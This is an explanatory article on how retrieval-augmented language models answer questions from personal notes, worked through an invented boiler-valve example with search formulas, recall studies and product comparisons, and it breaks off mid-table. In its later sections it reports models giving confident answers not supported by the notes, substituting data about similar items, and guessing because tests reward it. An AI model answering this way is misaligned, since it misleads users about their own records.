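# Can you trust a language model to answer questions from your own notes?

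## How does a language model answer questions from someone's notes?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. A search step finds passages in a document collection that are relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. The method lets a model use material that wasn't in its training data, such as a company's files or one person's notes, and developers don't have to retrain the model whenever the material changes. The answer usually cites the documents so that a reader can check it against them.

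Many products now use a language model to answer questions from personal material such as notes, saved articles, emails and call transcripts. In an invented example, someone with a faulty boiler has four notes.

- Note A (3 March): "Marek quotes 480 for the boiler valve."
- Note B (17 March): "Spoke to Marek again. It will be 520, said yes."
- Note C: the user's sister Ana paid 90 for her boiler service.
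- Note D: a clipped article on typical valve prices.

The user asks, "What did I agree to pay for the valve?" The right answer is 520. The user then asks, "When does the valve's warranty end?" None of the four notes contains the answer.

### From notes to a cited answer

The software first splits each document into passages, called "chunks", which it stores and retrieves as single units. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of characters, which can split a sentence or separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Other methods cut at paragraph and sentence boundaries, or where the subject seems to change, and some let neighbouring passages overlap. Longer passages keep more of the surrounding context, but they make the search less precise and bring in irrelevant text.

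The notes about the boiler are so short that each would form one passage. Note B would still be unclear on its own, because its "it" refers to the valve, and the word "valve" appears only in Note A, written two weeks earlier. Careful splitting is meant to keep a pronoun in the same passage as its noun, but here the user wrote them in separate notes.

Next, a separate model turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers. When a question comes in, the same model turns it into a list as well, and the software compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, each a list of *n* numbers,

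cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (|*q*| |*p*|),

where |*q*| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *q*. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, and a score of 0 that they have no direction in common. Suppose, with made-up lists of only two numbers, that the question is (0.8, 0.6), Note A is (0.9, 0.5) and Note B is (0.1, 0.9). Note A then scores 0.99 and Note B 0.68. The software sorts the passages by score and keeps the best few, and in an archive of several thousand notes a passage with Note B's score may not be among them.

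Many systems run a keyword search alongside the embedding search and merge the results, since each finds passages the other misses. A keyword search for "valve" would find Notes A and D but not Note B. Some systems add a reranker, another model that compares each retrieved passage with the question more closely and reorders the list.

The software then assembles a prompt, the text that the language model receives. The prompt contains an instruction (typically to answer only from the passages supplied), the passages with their labels, and the question. The model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. Each step depends on everything in the prompt and on model memory, which is what the model learned in training. The instruction makes the answer much more likely to follow the passages, but model memory can still affect it, so a general fact about valve warranties can turn up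 in an answer about this particular valve.

Either the model cites passages by writing their labels into its answer as it goes, or a later step looks for passages that match the finished sentences. Both kinds of citation can be wrong. The passage may not support the sentence, which developers call poor citation correctness, or it may support the sentence but have played no part in producing it, which they call poor citation faithfulness.

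A passage is relevant if it helps answer the question. In the boiler notes, Note A is relevant because it connects Marek with the valve, and Note B is relevant because it gives the final price. Note D is not relevant, even though it is about valves, because it doesn't help answer the question. Passages are sufficient context if together they contain enough to answer the question. Notes A and B together are sufficient, but Note B alone is not, because a model given only Note B could not tell what would cost 520.

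If the search returns Notes A, C and D, the model's prompt contains several prices but not the right one. The answer "You agreed to pay 480" would then be a hallucination, which is a claim that the model presents as coming from the notes but that the notes do not support. Note A records a quote, not an agreement. "You paid 90" would be a misattribution, because Ana made that payment. The model should abstain on the warranty question, which means saying that the notes do not contain the answer. A claim is grounded if the supplied passages support it, even if the claim is false.

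### Giving the model everything, or letting it search

Four notes need no search step because the software can put them all in the prompt, which ensures that the model receives both Note A and Note B. The whole collection must fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

Anthropic's chatbot Claude uses both arrangements in its "projects", which are workspaces where users upload documents. On paid plans, according to Anthropic's *What are projects?*, a project switches to retrieval automatically when the documents approach the context limit, which expands its capacity by up to ten times "while maintaining response quality". Anthropic gives no figures alongside this claim about quality. It explains elsewhere in its help centre that, after the switch, Claude uses a search tool to fetch relevant material instead of loading all of it. Claude can then get a question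 about Marek wrong because the search missed a note, which cannot happen while the project is small enough to load in full.

Similarly, Google's note-based assistant runs a retrieval step before answering when a notebook has many sources, according to the help page *Learn about Gemini Notebook*. The page also says that a more specific question helps that step find the right material. A free user can add 50 sources of up to 500,000 words each, or 25 million words in all, according to Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*.

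In another variant, the language model does the searching itself. Such a model, called an agent, runs tools in a loop. It searches, reads the results, and then searches again, opens a file or writes its answer. Docker's *RAG*, a guide for developers who build agents, explains that the agent gets a search tool for the collection and decides when to use it. This helps with the boiler question because the agent can base a second search on the results of the first, which a system that searches only once cannot do. A search for "valve price" finds Note A, which contains the name Marek, and a search for "Marek" then finds Note B.

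The extra searches take time, and the model decides when to stop, so it may stop too early. Note A looks like a complete answer, and an agent that stops there will report 480. A user who saw it searching may assume it was careful.

More of these products now use agents. Notion, a note-taking and document service for teams, sells a "Research Mode" that breaks a question into several steps and takes minutes to write a report. Anthropic is testing a new version of projects in which Claude splits a task into parallel threads, each starting with the project's files, instructions and memory.

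### What counts as the user's own material

Gemini Notebook is the best-known product built on a user's own sources. Google first showed it in 2023 as Project Tailwind, then renamed it NotebookLM, and gave it its current name on 16 July 2026. Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, called it "the same standalone product" and counted more than 30 million people and over 600,000 organisations among its users. Tests of NotebookLM from earlier years therefore used older models, though the product's purpose was the same.

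The Gemini app, Google's general chatbot, has its own "notebooks", and the similar name causes some confusion. Google's *Try notebooks in Gemini to easily keep track of projects* describes them as "personal knowledge bases". They synchronise with the standalone product, so a source added or deleted in one is also added or deleted in the other. The rules for answering differ, though. Chats with a notebook in the Gemini app can include web searches and any other Gemini tool, according to Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*.

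Users of the standalone product had to upload every source by hand until April 2025, when Bignell (2025), in *New in NotebookLM*, announced a button that searches the web for sources on a topic. On 8 June 2026, *Do better research with NotebookLM* (Wuellner and Bin Shafqat, 2026) presented a larger update. This version can start from a loose question, find web pages through Google Search and add them to the notebook. It can also write and run code on its own cloud computer. Google first released the update to subscribers to its most expensive plan and some business customers, then announced in July that subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan would get it over the following weeks.

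Accounts differ on whether users choose the sources that the new search adds. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat told users that they remain in control of what they add. Sood (2026), in *Google just made NotebookLM a lot more useful with its biggest upgrade*, likewise reported that people still choose which sources go in, but The Decoder's *Google's NotebookLM now runs its own cloud computer with code execution* reports that the tool adds them automatically. Google's instructions for the search panel support the first account, at least for sources added through that panel. The user sees a list of results, each with a title, a short description and a link, and ticks the ones to import, which can be done without reading the pages themselves.

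Google's *Use chat in Gemini Notebook* still includes a tip saying that chat responses "only use data from your sources", but further down it describes a chat that can search the web and works "with or without sources". The tip probably refers to ordinary chat and the later text to the newer agent functions, which Google labels experimental. Google does not make this distinction itself, so users cannot tell from the page whether a given answer used only the sources in their notebook.

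Even when an answer draws only on a notebook's sources, those sources may include text that a language model wrote. A user can import a report from Deep Research, Google's automatic web researcher. Users can also add chats from the Gemini app, and those chats may draw on web searches. A later answer can then cite the model's text as a source.

Suppose the tool answers the warranty question by finding a manufacturer's page that gives two years for valves of a certain type, and the user accepts the page as a source. "The warranty lasts two years" is now grounded in the notebook and has a working citation. But the notes don't record which make of valve Marek is fitting, or when, so the answer is about valves in general, though it may still be useful. The only remaining sign of this is that the citation leads to a web page instead of a note, which the user will notice only if they check it.

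Google's own evaluation of the June update only compares the new system with the old one, so it does not establish how reliable the answers are. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat reported that the new system won more than 65% of side-by-side comparisons on average, rising to 69.9% for analyzing large documents and 78.2% for web research. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference, so the improvement is substantial. But a system can win most of these comparisons and still make many errors. The "accuracy and quality" category also combines an answer's correctness with its relevance and its grounding in the user's sources, and an answer can do well on one of these and badly on another.

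Other products also combine a person's notes with other sources. Notion's *Enterprise Search* describes a tool that answers questions from the user's workspace and from connected services such as Slack and Google Drive, with citations, "using only the sources you choose", which can include the web. OpenAI's ChatGPT started as a general chatbot and can now also answer from a person's Notion pages. According to OpenAI's *Notion*, ChatGPT refers to those pages automatically when they are relevant, for people who connected the two under an earlier arrangement.

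### How personal notes differ from other documents

People usually write notes for themselves, so they leave out context that most documents would give other readers. "It will be 520, said yes" leaves out the object, the currency and the person who said yes. Neither Marek note has a year, and nothing explains who Marek is. Note C has no date. The two prices contradict each other, and only the order of the dates and the word "again" show that the second replaced the first. A person who keeps notes for ten years will have thousands of lines like these, about several different people named Marek.

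A model also can't fill the gaps from memory, because private notes are mostly absent from the text that models learn from. Google promises not to train Gemini Notebook on users' data unless they send feedback, and Notion's contracts forbid its AI suppliers to train on customers' data. A wrong answer about a famous person may conflict with what the model learned in training, but an answer of 480 wouldn't, and it is an ordinary price for a valve.

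How people write and file notes also depends on how they expect to find them again. This was the main finding of *How People Manage Knowledge in their "Second Brains"* (Ferreira, Segura and colleagues, 2025), a study based on hour-long interviews with seven computer science researchers at a Brazilian laboratory. All of them used the note-taking app Obsidian, and they showed how they used their own collections during the interviews. One participant who relied on folders to find notes kept everything in folders. Another added tags for "future me" and tried "to be nice to him".

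Obsidian offers four ways to find a note again: a search box, a list of tags, tags inside notes, and links between notes. The participants stored information in these tags and links. One used tags to mark a note as evidence, a conclusion or a definition. Another, when he feared he would forget what a note meant, added a link to the Slack conversation behind it. A system that embeds only the text of each passage loses the tag, and it keeps the link but not the conversation. Products vary in whether they keep this information. It matters most for the shortest notes, where the folder and tag may carry more of the meaning than the words do.

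The structure is not always reliable either. One participant put every new note in an inbox and sorted it about once a week, so part of his collection was always unsorted. Another had managed well with one collection but found three confusing. Ferreira and colleagues also noticed that when a user clicks on a folder and then on the button for a new note, the app creates the note outside that folder.

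Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that seven researchers at one laboratory cannot represent everyone who keeps notes. Computer scientists who use Obsidian are probably tidier than most. The interviews did not cover AI features, so they give no evidence on how well a language model handles such collections. They do show that these people wrote for a reader who would return by a familiar route and recognise what was there. A search step that compares embeddings finds notes by a different route, without the author's memory of them.

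### Three things to trust

A user who accepts the answer "520" is trusting that the search was complete, that the notes support the answer, and that the notes are right.

The user can't judge whether an answer is complete from the cited notes alone. If another note, from 24 March, recorded that Marek came down to 500, an answer of 520 that cited Note B would look correct but be out of date. The search step can miss such a note, and sometimes the note isn't there to be searched. Gemini Notebook does not import comments or footnotes from Google files, so it would miss a price that the user had added as a comment. Files from Google Drive update every few minutes, but if the user loses access to one, chats stop referring to it.

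Completeness matters even more when the system finds no answer. "Your notes do not mention a warranty" is a claim about every note, so no citation can prove it. Google says Gemini Notebook may fail to answer because the information is not in the sources, the question was too vague for the retrieval step, or a source's wording set off a safety filter. A failure to answer therefore does not prove that the notes lack the information.

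Support is easier to check, because the evidence is on the screen. In Gemini Notebook, the user can hover over a citation to read the quoted text, or select it to see the quotation in context. If a source is very short, the citation refers to the whole source. When makers call answers "grounded", they mostly mean that the sources support them. One citation may not be enough to show this. Note B supports the figure of 520 and the agreement, but a reader also needs Note A to see that the agreement was about the valve.

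An answer can be grounded in the notes and still be false, because the notes themselves may be wrong. If the user misheard Marek or typed the wrong figure, a system that worked perfectly would still answer "You agreed to pay 520." The user might discover the mistake by checking Marek's invoice, but not by searching the same four notes again. An answer can also be correct without any support from the notes, as when a model says from model memory alone that the warranty on Marek's valve is two years and happens to be right.

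## Does the search step find the notes that matter?

The right answer about the valve needs both Note A and Note B. In a large collection, the model receives both only if the search ranks both near the top.

### How a search scores notes

Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. The usual formula is BM25. For a question *q* and a passage *d*, it adds up, over every word *t* in the question,

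IDF(*t*) × *f* × (*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*)),

where *f* is the number of times *t* occurs in the passage and *L* is the passage's length divided by the average length. The settings *k*₁ and *b* are commonly 1.2 and 0.75. In a passage of average length, a second occurrence of a word then raises its contribution by 38%, and no amount of repetition can raise it beyond 2.2 times the contribution of a single occurrence.

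The first factor, IDF, gives rare words more weight. If *n* of the *N* passages in the collection contain the word,

IDF(*t*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)).

In a collection of 5,000 notes, a name that occurs in 10 of them has a weight of 6.2, and a word that occurs in 1,000 has a weight of 1.6. Removing common words such as "what" and "for" from the question about the valve leaves "agree", "pay" and "valve". Note B contains none of these, so its BM25 score is zero.

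Embedding search ranks passages by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the question's, so it can find a passage that shares no words with the question. Suppose the first number in each embedding measures how much a text is about valves, and the second how much it is about agreeing and paying. (The numbers in real embeddings have no such simple meanings.) The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), as before.

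| Note | Invented embedding | Cosine similarity | Contains "valve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Marek's quote | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.99 | Yes |
| D: article on valve prices | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.95 | Yes |
| C: Ana's boiler service | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.84 | No |
| B: "It will be 520, said yes" | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.68 | No |

For Note D, the calculation is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.949) = 0.95. A search that returns two passages gives the model Notes A and D. A careful model would then answer "Marek quoted 480 for the valve" and cite Note A. This claim is true and grounded in what the search returned, but it is the wrong answer to the question because the user agreed to pay 520.

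Hybrid search merges the results of the two methods. One way is to rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. Another is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores, gives each passage 1/(60 + its rank) for each list it appears in, and adds these values. If Note A comes first and Note D second in both lists, their totals are 0.033 and 0.032. Notes B and C appear only in the embedding list and get 0.016 each. Merging doesn't help here, because both methods rank Note B too low.

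### Measuring a search

To test a search, researchers first label the passages relevant to each question. Three common measures compare these labels with the first *k* passages the search returns.

- **Precision at *k*** is the share of the *k* returned passages that are relevant. Of Notes A and D, only Note A is relevant, so precision at 2 is 1/2.
- **Recall at *k*** is the share of all the relevant passages in the collection that the search returned. It returned one of the two relevant notes, so recall at 2 is also 1/2. A third passage would be Note C, which would lower precision to 1/3 and leave recall unchanged.
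- **Mean reciprocal rank** uses the position of the first relevant passage. Note A is first, so the reciprocal rank is 1/1 = 1. If the user also asks what Ana paid, and Note C comes second, that question scores 1/2. The mean over the two questions is 0.75.

The search for the valve's price gets a perfect reciprocal rank even though it missed the price. A high mean reciprocal rank is therefore weak evidence that a search finds both notes when a question needs two. The scores also depend on which notes the tester labels relevant. If only Note B counts, because it alone gives the agreed price, recall at 2 falls to 0 and the reciprocal rank to 1/4.

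A user can estimate precision by reading the returned passages, since an article on typical prices is plainly no help. They can't estimate recall this way, because it also depends on the relevant notes that the search missed. Nothing on the screen shows that Note B exists, and the user has no reason to look for it unless they remember the second call.

### How often searches miss personal notes

Hattori (2026), in *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG*, measured recall on one person's history in the chat app LINE. The history contained 358,896 messages, grouped into 22,329 passages. Hattori used NotebookLM to generate questions about the history, checked them against the messages, and kept 100.

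Keyword search over the raw messages had a recall at 5 (the share of key passages that appear in the top five results) of 0.427. This rose to 0.584 when each passage also included a summary by a language model, and embedding search over the same enlarged passages reached 0.549. The best combination reached 0.697, but its top five results contained no key passage for 22 of the 100 questions. Hattori chose it from 126 combinations by their results on these same questions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

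The two methods often succeeded on different questions. Both put a key passage in the top five for 45 questions, only keyword search did for 20, and only embedding search did for 16. At least one method therefore succeeded on 81 questions, but the combination succeeded on only 78, so merging must have pushed the key passages out of the top five for at least three.

This was one person's chat history, and one person did the labelling. Hattori labelled only 910 candidates and treated everything else as irrelevant, so the figures could be off in either direction. The keyword search also discarded most words written in one of the Japanese scripts, which probably hurt its results on casual messages.

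Recall was higher in a test on 18 months of records from one person's wearable camera, but the task was easier. Every question named a date, and the software searched only that day's records, about 54 on average. In *A RAG Approach for Multi-Modal Open-ended Lifelog Question-Answering*, Tran, Pham and colleagues (2025) turned the images into short descriptions with times and places. Recall at 5 was 0.68 for keyword search and 0.78 for embedding search. Returning 20 records instead of five raised the recall of embedding search to 0.94 but lowered its precision to 0.09, so only about one in eleven returned records was relevant.

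### Why a search misses a note

Note B is a passage cut off from its context. Splitting a long document into passages causes the same problem. For example, a travel diary may name Lisbon only in its heading, while a later passage mentions just "the hotel". *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) introduced a set of tests in which passages depend on the rest of their document, and standard search methods did much worse on them. Splitting can also remove a document's author and date, so the right passage may contain nothing that matches a question about "the report Ana sent in May".

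A question can also use different words from the note, or refer to a time or a person instead of a topic. Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *REMORA*, describe an assistant that records conversations and answers questions about them, designed partly for people with memory loss. They wrote a test collection of 25 conversations and 250 questions, of which 180 have an answer in the conversations. For each of these 180, they measured the overlap between the question and the passage that answers it by dividing the number of content words they share by the number of distinct content words in the two texts together. The valve question has an overlap of 1/7, or 0.14, with Note A and 0 with Note B.

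| Type of question | Example | Mean word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Asks about "tablets" when the record has "medicine" | 0.016 |
| Time | "What did she say yesterday?" | 0.027 |
| Person | "What task did Maaz assign me?" | 0.072 |
| Place | "Where did I keep my documents?" | 0.116 |
| Exact identifier | "What was the tablet called?" | 0.203 |

Keyword search has almost nothing to match when a question paraphrases a note or is as vague as "What did she say yesterday?" Embedding search can handle the paraphrase, but the vague question has hardly any topic for it to compare. Keyword search easily finds exact identifiers, such as a drug's name or an invoice number, whereas an embedding may represent a rare name poorly because it captures general meaning.

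Jawaid and colleagues conclude that a memory assistant must combine several methods, including one that follows links between people and records and one that favours recent records. They say they had not yet measured retrieval, so this conclusion is untested. The low overlaps are also partly due to the design, because they screened the paraphrases for shared words. For 24 of the 36 questions about time, embedding search at first ranked the right passage in the top three, since a short conversation contains few alternatives. They then added decoy passages until it no longer did. A personal archive contains many natural decoys, so the harder version may be more realistic, but how much the extra methods help still has to be measured.

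Keyword search can miss a relevant note even when the question includes a date. Tran and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of keyword search to differences in format. For example, "9:24 PM" does not match "21:24", and "January 01, 2020" does not match "01/01/2020".

Near-duplicates take up places in the results. If the user had clipped the article on valve prices three times, the copies would have nearly identical embeddings, so they would all rank above Note B. An old draft can displace a corrected version in the same way. REMORA merges revisions of the same record for this reason.

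### Questions that need every matching note

To answer "How often did I have a migraine last year?", a model needs every matching diary entry. If the diary mentions 40 migraines and the search returns ten passages with one migraine each, the search has found at most a quarter of them, a recall of 0.25. A model that counts only what it received will answer "ten times", and all ten citations will be accurate even though the total is too low.

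*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "find all" questions from "find one" questions. The exact answer to a "find all" question combines the matches from every passage in the collection, with duplicates merged. A search that returns a fixed number of results only approximates this answer, because it ignores most of the collection. The paper's alternative clarifies the question, narrows the collection in steps that the system can undo, and then checks the remaining passages in batches. In the paper's tests, it found up to five times as much of the evidence as other search and agent methods.

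In Hattori's chat history, recall at 5 was 0.789 for questions about a specific person or thing but 0.345 for questions about habits, roles and trends. The second figure is based on only 17 questions and has a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.55. With a slightly different combination of methods, nine of the 17 questions had no key passage in the top five results, but extending the results to 20 passages found one for four of those nine.

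Search can miss some of the facts a question needs, even when it needs only a few. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested embedding search on questions that each needed two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten passages contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. In another test, they placed two needed facts in a text of a million characters. The search had to return 920 passages, more than a fifth of the text, to find both.

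Some systems use a separate tool to count, and whether it runs can also depend on how the question is worded. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) tested a memory system whose counter starts when the question contains certain keywords. On records of software agents' actions, the system correctly answered 97.2% of counting questions phrased with "how many times" and 8.3% of those phrased with "how often".

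### Which remedies work

Combined search usually improves the average result but makes some individual results worse. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) compared it with embedding search on seven public collections, using a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages are ranked higher. Ranking passages by a weighted average of the two methods' scores improved the average result on all seven collections, by 0.008 to 0.051. But it ranked relevant passages worse on 8% to 21% of questions, depending on the collection. Most of these passages moved down within the top ten, and the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top ten fell on 1% to 7% of questions. Reciprocal rank fusion, the combining method that software guides most often recommend, did worse on average than embedding search alone on five of the seven collections.

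Smaller tests also gave conflicting results. In *StratRAG* (2026), combined search had a recall at 5 of 0.905 on 200 questions, against 0.860 for embedding search and 0.815 for keyword search. In *AB-RAG* (2026), where each question had only about ten candidate passages, embedding search alone scored 92.9%, against 88.2% for combined search. *AB-RAG* attributes this to keyword search bringing in passages that shared words with the question but did not answer it.

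The best balance between keyword and embedding search for public documents may not suit personal notes. Chauhan and Agarwal gave embedding search 70% of the weight. For questions where only keyword search found a relevant passage, this lowered the passage's rank in 87% to 95% of cases. Such questions made up at most 7% of each of their collections but 20% of Hattori's. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different cutoffs and kinds of passage, but it suggests that chats and notes full of names need more weight on exact words.

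Reranking gives more consistent gains. In *AB-RAG*'s test on a large collection, it raised combined search's recall at 5 from 79.8% to 86.6%. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) scored results from 0 to 1 on how early they cover the evidence, and reranking raised the score by 0.04 to 0.06 in almost every arrangement they tried. Reranking can also introduce errors. On three of Chauhan and Agarwal's collections, it repaired 71% to 90% of the questions that merging had harmed, but it harmed others, and on two of the three the total number of harmed questions did not fall.

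A reranker also cannot promote a passage that is missing from its list of candidates. In Hattori's best pairing, the top 200 results from each method together contained 94% of the key passages, so a reranker could not recover the other 6%. Even if Note B were among the candidates, the reranker would have only the text "It will be 520, said yes", which doesn't indicate that the note concerns a valve.

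Adding context to each passage addresses that problem. A language model can write a sentence or two about where the passage comes from, or the software can attach the document's title and headings. Anthropic reported in 2024 that generated context reduced failed searches by 35% to 49% on its own tests. Kuehlkamp and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on Wikipedia articles and research papers. Cutting at section boundaries instead of at a fixed length raised the score by 0.041 on the Wikipedia articles and 0.019 on the papers, and adding the real headings raised it by another 0.011 and 0.009. Headings from unrelated documents gave no such gain, so the benefit came from the headings' meaning, not just the extra text. Adding generated context to fixed-length passages did worse than cutting at section boundaries alone.

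Results elsewhere depend on the material. *chATLAS* (2026), which describes an assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment, reports that generated context helped more than retraining the embedding model on the experiment's documents. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that added context helps a search across many documents but hurts a search within one, probably because it makes passages from the same document look more alike. Added context might therefore worsen searches of a diary kept in a single long file. These methods might not help the search find Note B, because they take context from the passage's own document, and the word "valve" is in another note. A folder name or title such as "Boiler repair" would help if the software included it in the embedding.

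An agent that searches repeatedly can follow the link from the valve to Marek and then to Note B. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), a single search placed 8.4% of the relevant documents first, while agents that could search again and open documents reached 43.5% and 49.6% with two different models. A better single search would probably have narrowed the gap, because the one tested was a company's own system that gave up some quality for speed and scale. The agents also used nearly five tool calls per question on average.

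For an agent, simple keyword search may be enough. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 116 questions about long chat histories, using either exact text-pattern matching or embedding search. When results went straight into the prompt, every combination of model and agent software answered more questions correctly with pattern matching, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. When the software saved the results to a file for the agent to open, embedding search did better in five of ten combinations. The agent software mattered about as much as the search method. With pattern matching, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in the researchers' own software and 76.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

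Two features of the test may have favoured pattern matching. The researchers had extracted dates and events into separate records beforehand, which makes questions about time much easier. Their own software also gave agents 15 results from an embedding search at the start of each question, so those agents may not have relied on pattern matching alone.

### Long prompts in place of search

Banerjee and colleagues twice compared search with putting whole documents in the prompt. On the news questions, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly with a long prompt and 60% with ten retrieved passages. They point out that this comparison was uneven, because the long prompt always contained the needed articles plus 20 others, while the search had to find them among 609.

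The second comparison gave both approaches the same eleven research papers per question. The long prompt scored higher than retrieval with all five models, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 38 questions were answerable, so a difference of 0.05 amounts to about two answers, but long prompts also did better in a run of 200 questions with three other models. Each question identified its paper by an author's surname or part of the title, which a retrieved paragraph usually lacks. Adding the titles and abstracts back to the retrieved paragraphs improved the results for four of the five models, so part of the long prompt's advantage came from information that was lost when the papers were split.

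Long prompts also cost more to process. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) recommends them when the evidence is spread across many documents, and recommends search when the evidence is sparse and the search is accurate. By that advice, a year's migraine diary should go into the prompt in full. Search is better for finding the price of the valve, which is in two notes among thousands, provided that it can connect "It will be 520" with the valve.

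## What happens when the notes do not contain the answer?

A search set to return five passages returns five even if none of them contains the answer. For the question "When does the valve's warranty end?", it would rank Note A (Marek's quote) and Note D (the article on valve prices) near the top, because both are about valves. Neither mentions a warranty, so the model should abstain. But it may write "The valve has a two-year warranty", in the same tone as an answer that came from the notes.

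### Why a model may answer anyway

When the notes do not contain the answer, a language model can produce a plausible one from its training. For example, if the notes omit the length of a warranty, the model is likely to answer "two years", because that is a common warranty period and its training text contained many warranties.

Training and testing also encourage guessing. Tests usually give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A model with a 30% chance of being right about the warranty would average 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing for this reason, much as students do in an exam. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident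 ones, which rewards a model for sounding sure.

The wording of an answer therefore gives little warning that it is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a word like "probably" is a reason to check, but its absence is not much reassurance.

Models do worse when the passages almost answer the question. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested this by giving 27 models access to the wiki for the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025, then asking 300 questions about things that the wiki covered only later. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides (the answer is 4). The old wiki lists values for leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, but not copper. One model correctly replied that the passages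 did not contain the answer. Another said that copper horse armour was not a recognised item, gave it 0 points, and provided the figure for gold instead.

Each question began with a short scene, such as riding a horse across the plains, which drew the search towards familiar pages. Without the scenes, the rate at which models correctly declined to answer rose from 50.9% to 57.4% on average, and all ten models tested improved. Background that a user adds to a question could also make a model less likely to decline correctly if it brings in passages about everything in the question except the missing fact.

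### When the passages are not sufficient

A tester needs a way to decide whether a model should have abstained. Many later studies use the definition proposed in *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which counts passages as sufficient if they support a plausible and definite answer to the question. That answer doesn't have to be true, so a tester can apply the definition without knowing the right answer, and a mistaken note can be sufficient.

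Under this definition, a text is not sufficient if it leaves out a link needed to reach the answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. By the same standard, an article on typical valve warranties would not be sufficient for the warranty question.

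Joren and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to label questions in bulk, giving it written instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81% for a simple check of whether the known right answer appeared in the text.

In tests on three public question sets, leading models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. The models also abstained less often overall when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is desirable, because the passages made many of the questions answerable.

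The models also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model filled a gap from memory. Blocking every answer with insufficient context would lose these correct answers. This may not matter to someone asking about their own notes, because the notes do not support such answers even when they are true.

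Later studies conflict on whether searching helps a model to abstain. In Thakur and colleagues' test, correct abstentions rose from 17.1% without a search to 56.4% with one. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found that they fell from 54.7% to 47.7% across nine models. The results probably differ because the questions did. Many of Xie and colleagues' questions have no answer anywhere, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and a model can often detect that from the wording alone. Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft questions look ordinary and have real answers that are missing from the collection. The warranty question is like that too, so the Minecraft result is the better guide to personal notes.

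In both studies, repeated searching reduced abstention. When Thakur and colleagues let models search up to two more times, correct abstentions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. One model, asked about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, abstained after the first search. Further searching turned up a page on the Magma Cube, and the model described that creature instead. This is a drawback of the agents that did well at following the link from the valve to Marek. An agent that keeps looking for the warranty has more chances to find the one on Ana's boiler instead.

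Models are also more likely to abstain when the retrieved passages suggest that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues found that models abstained on 89% to 99% of unanswerable questions when every retrieved document suggested that there was no answer, but on only 16% to 20% when every document seemed to support one. Documents suggesting that there was no answer made up 13% to 22% of what the search returned for these questions. They are probably rarer still in personal notes, because hardly anyone would write down that Marek didn't mention the warranty.

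### A test of three commercial products

In August 2026, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (*Why RAGs Hallucinate*) compared RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, which sells chatbots built on a customer's documents. They took 1,000 short factual questions from a public set, collected one web document for each, and uploaded the same 1,000 documents to every product. A check then showed that the collection did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions. They kept those questions because a product that relies on its documents should decline to answer them.

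Each product received every question three times, which gave 54 trials per product in which the notes did not contain the answer. A small model sorted the replies into answers and abstentions. Three judge models from different companies then graded the answers by majority vote, with the product's identity hidden. All three agreed on 98.9% of the grades.

| Product | Language model | Correct, out of all questions | Abstained | Correct when answering | Absent-answer trials answered |
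|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) |
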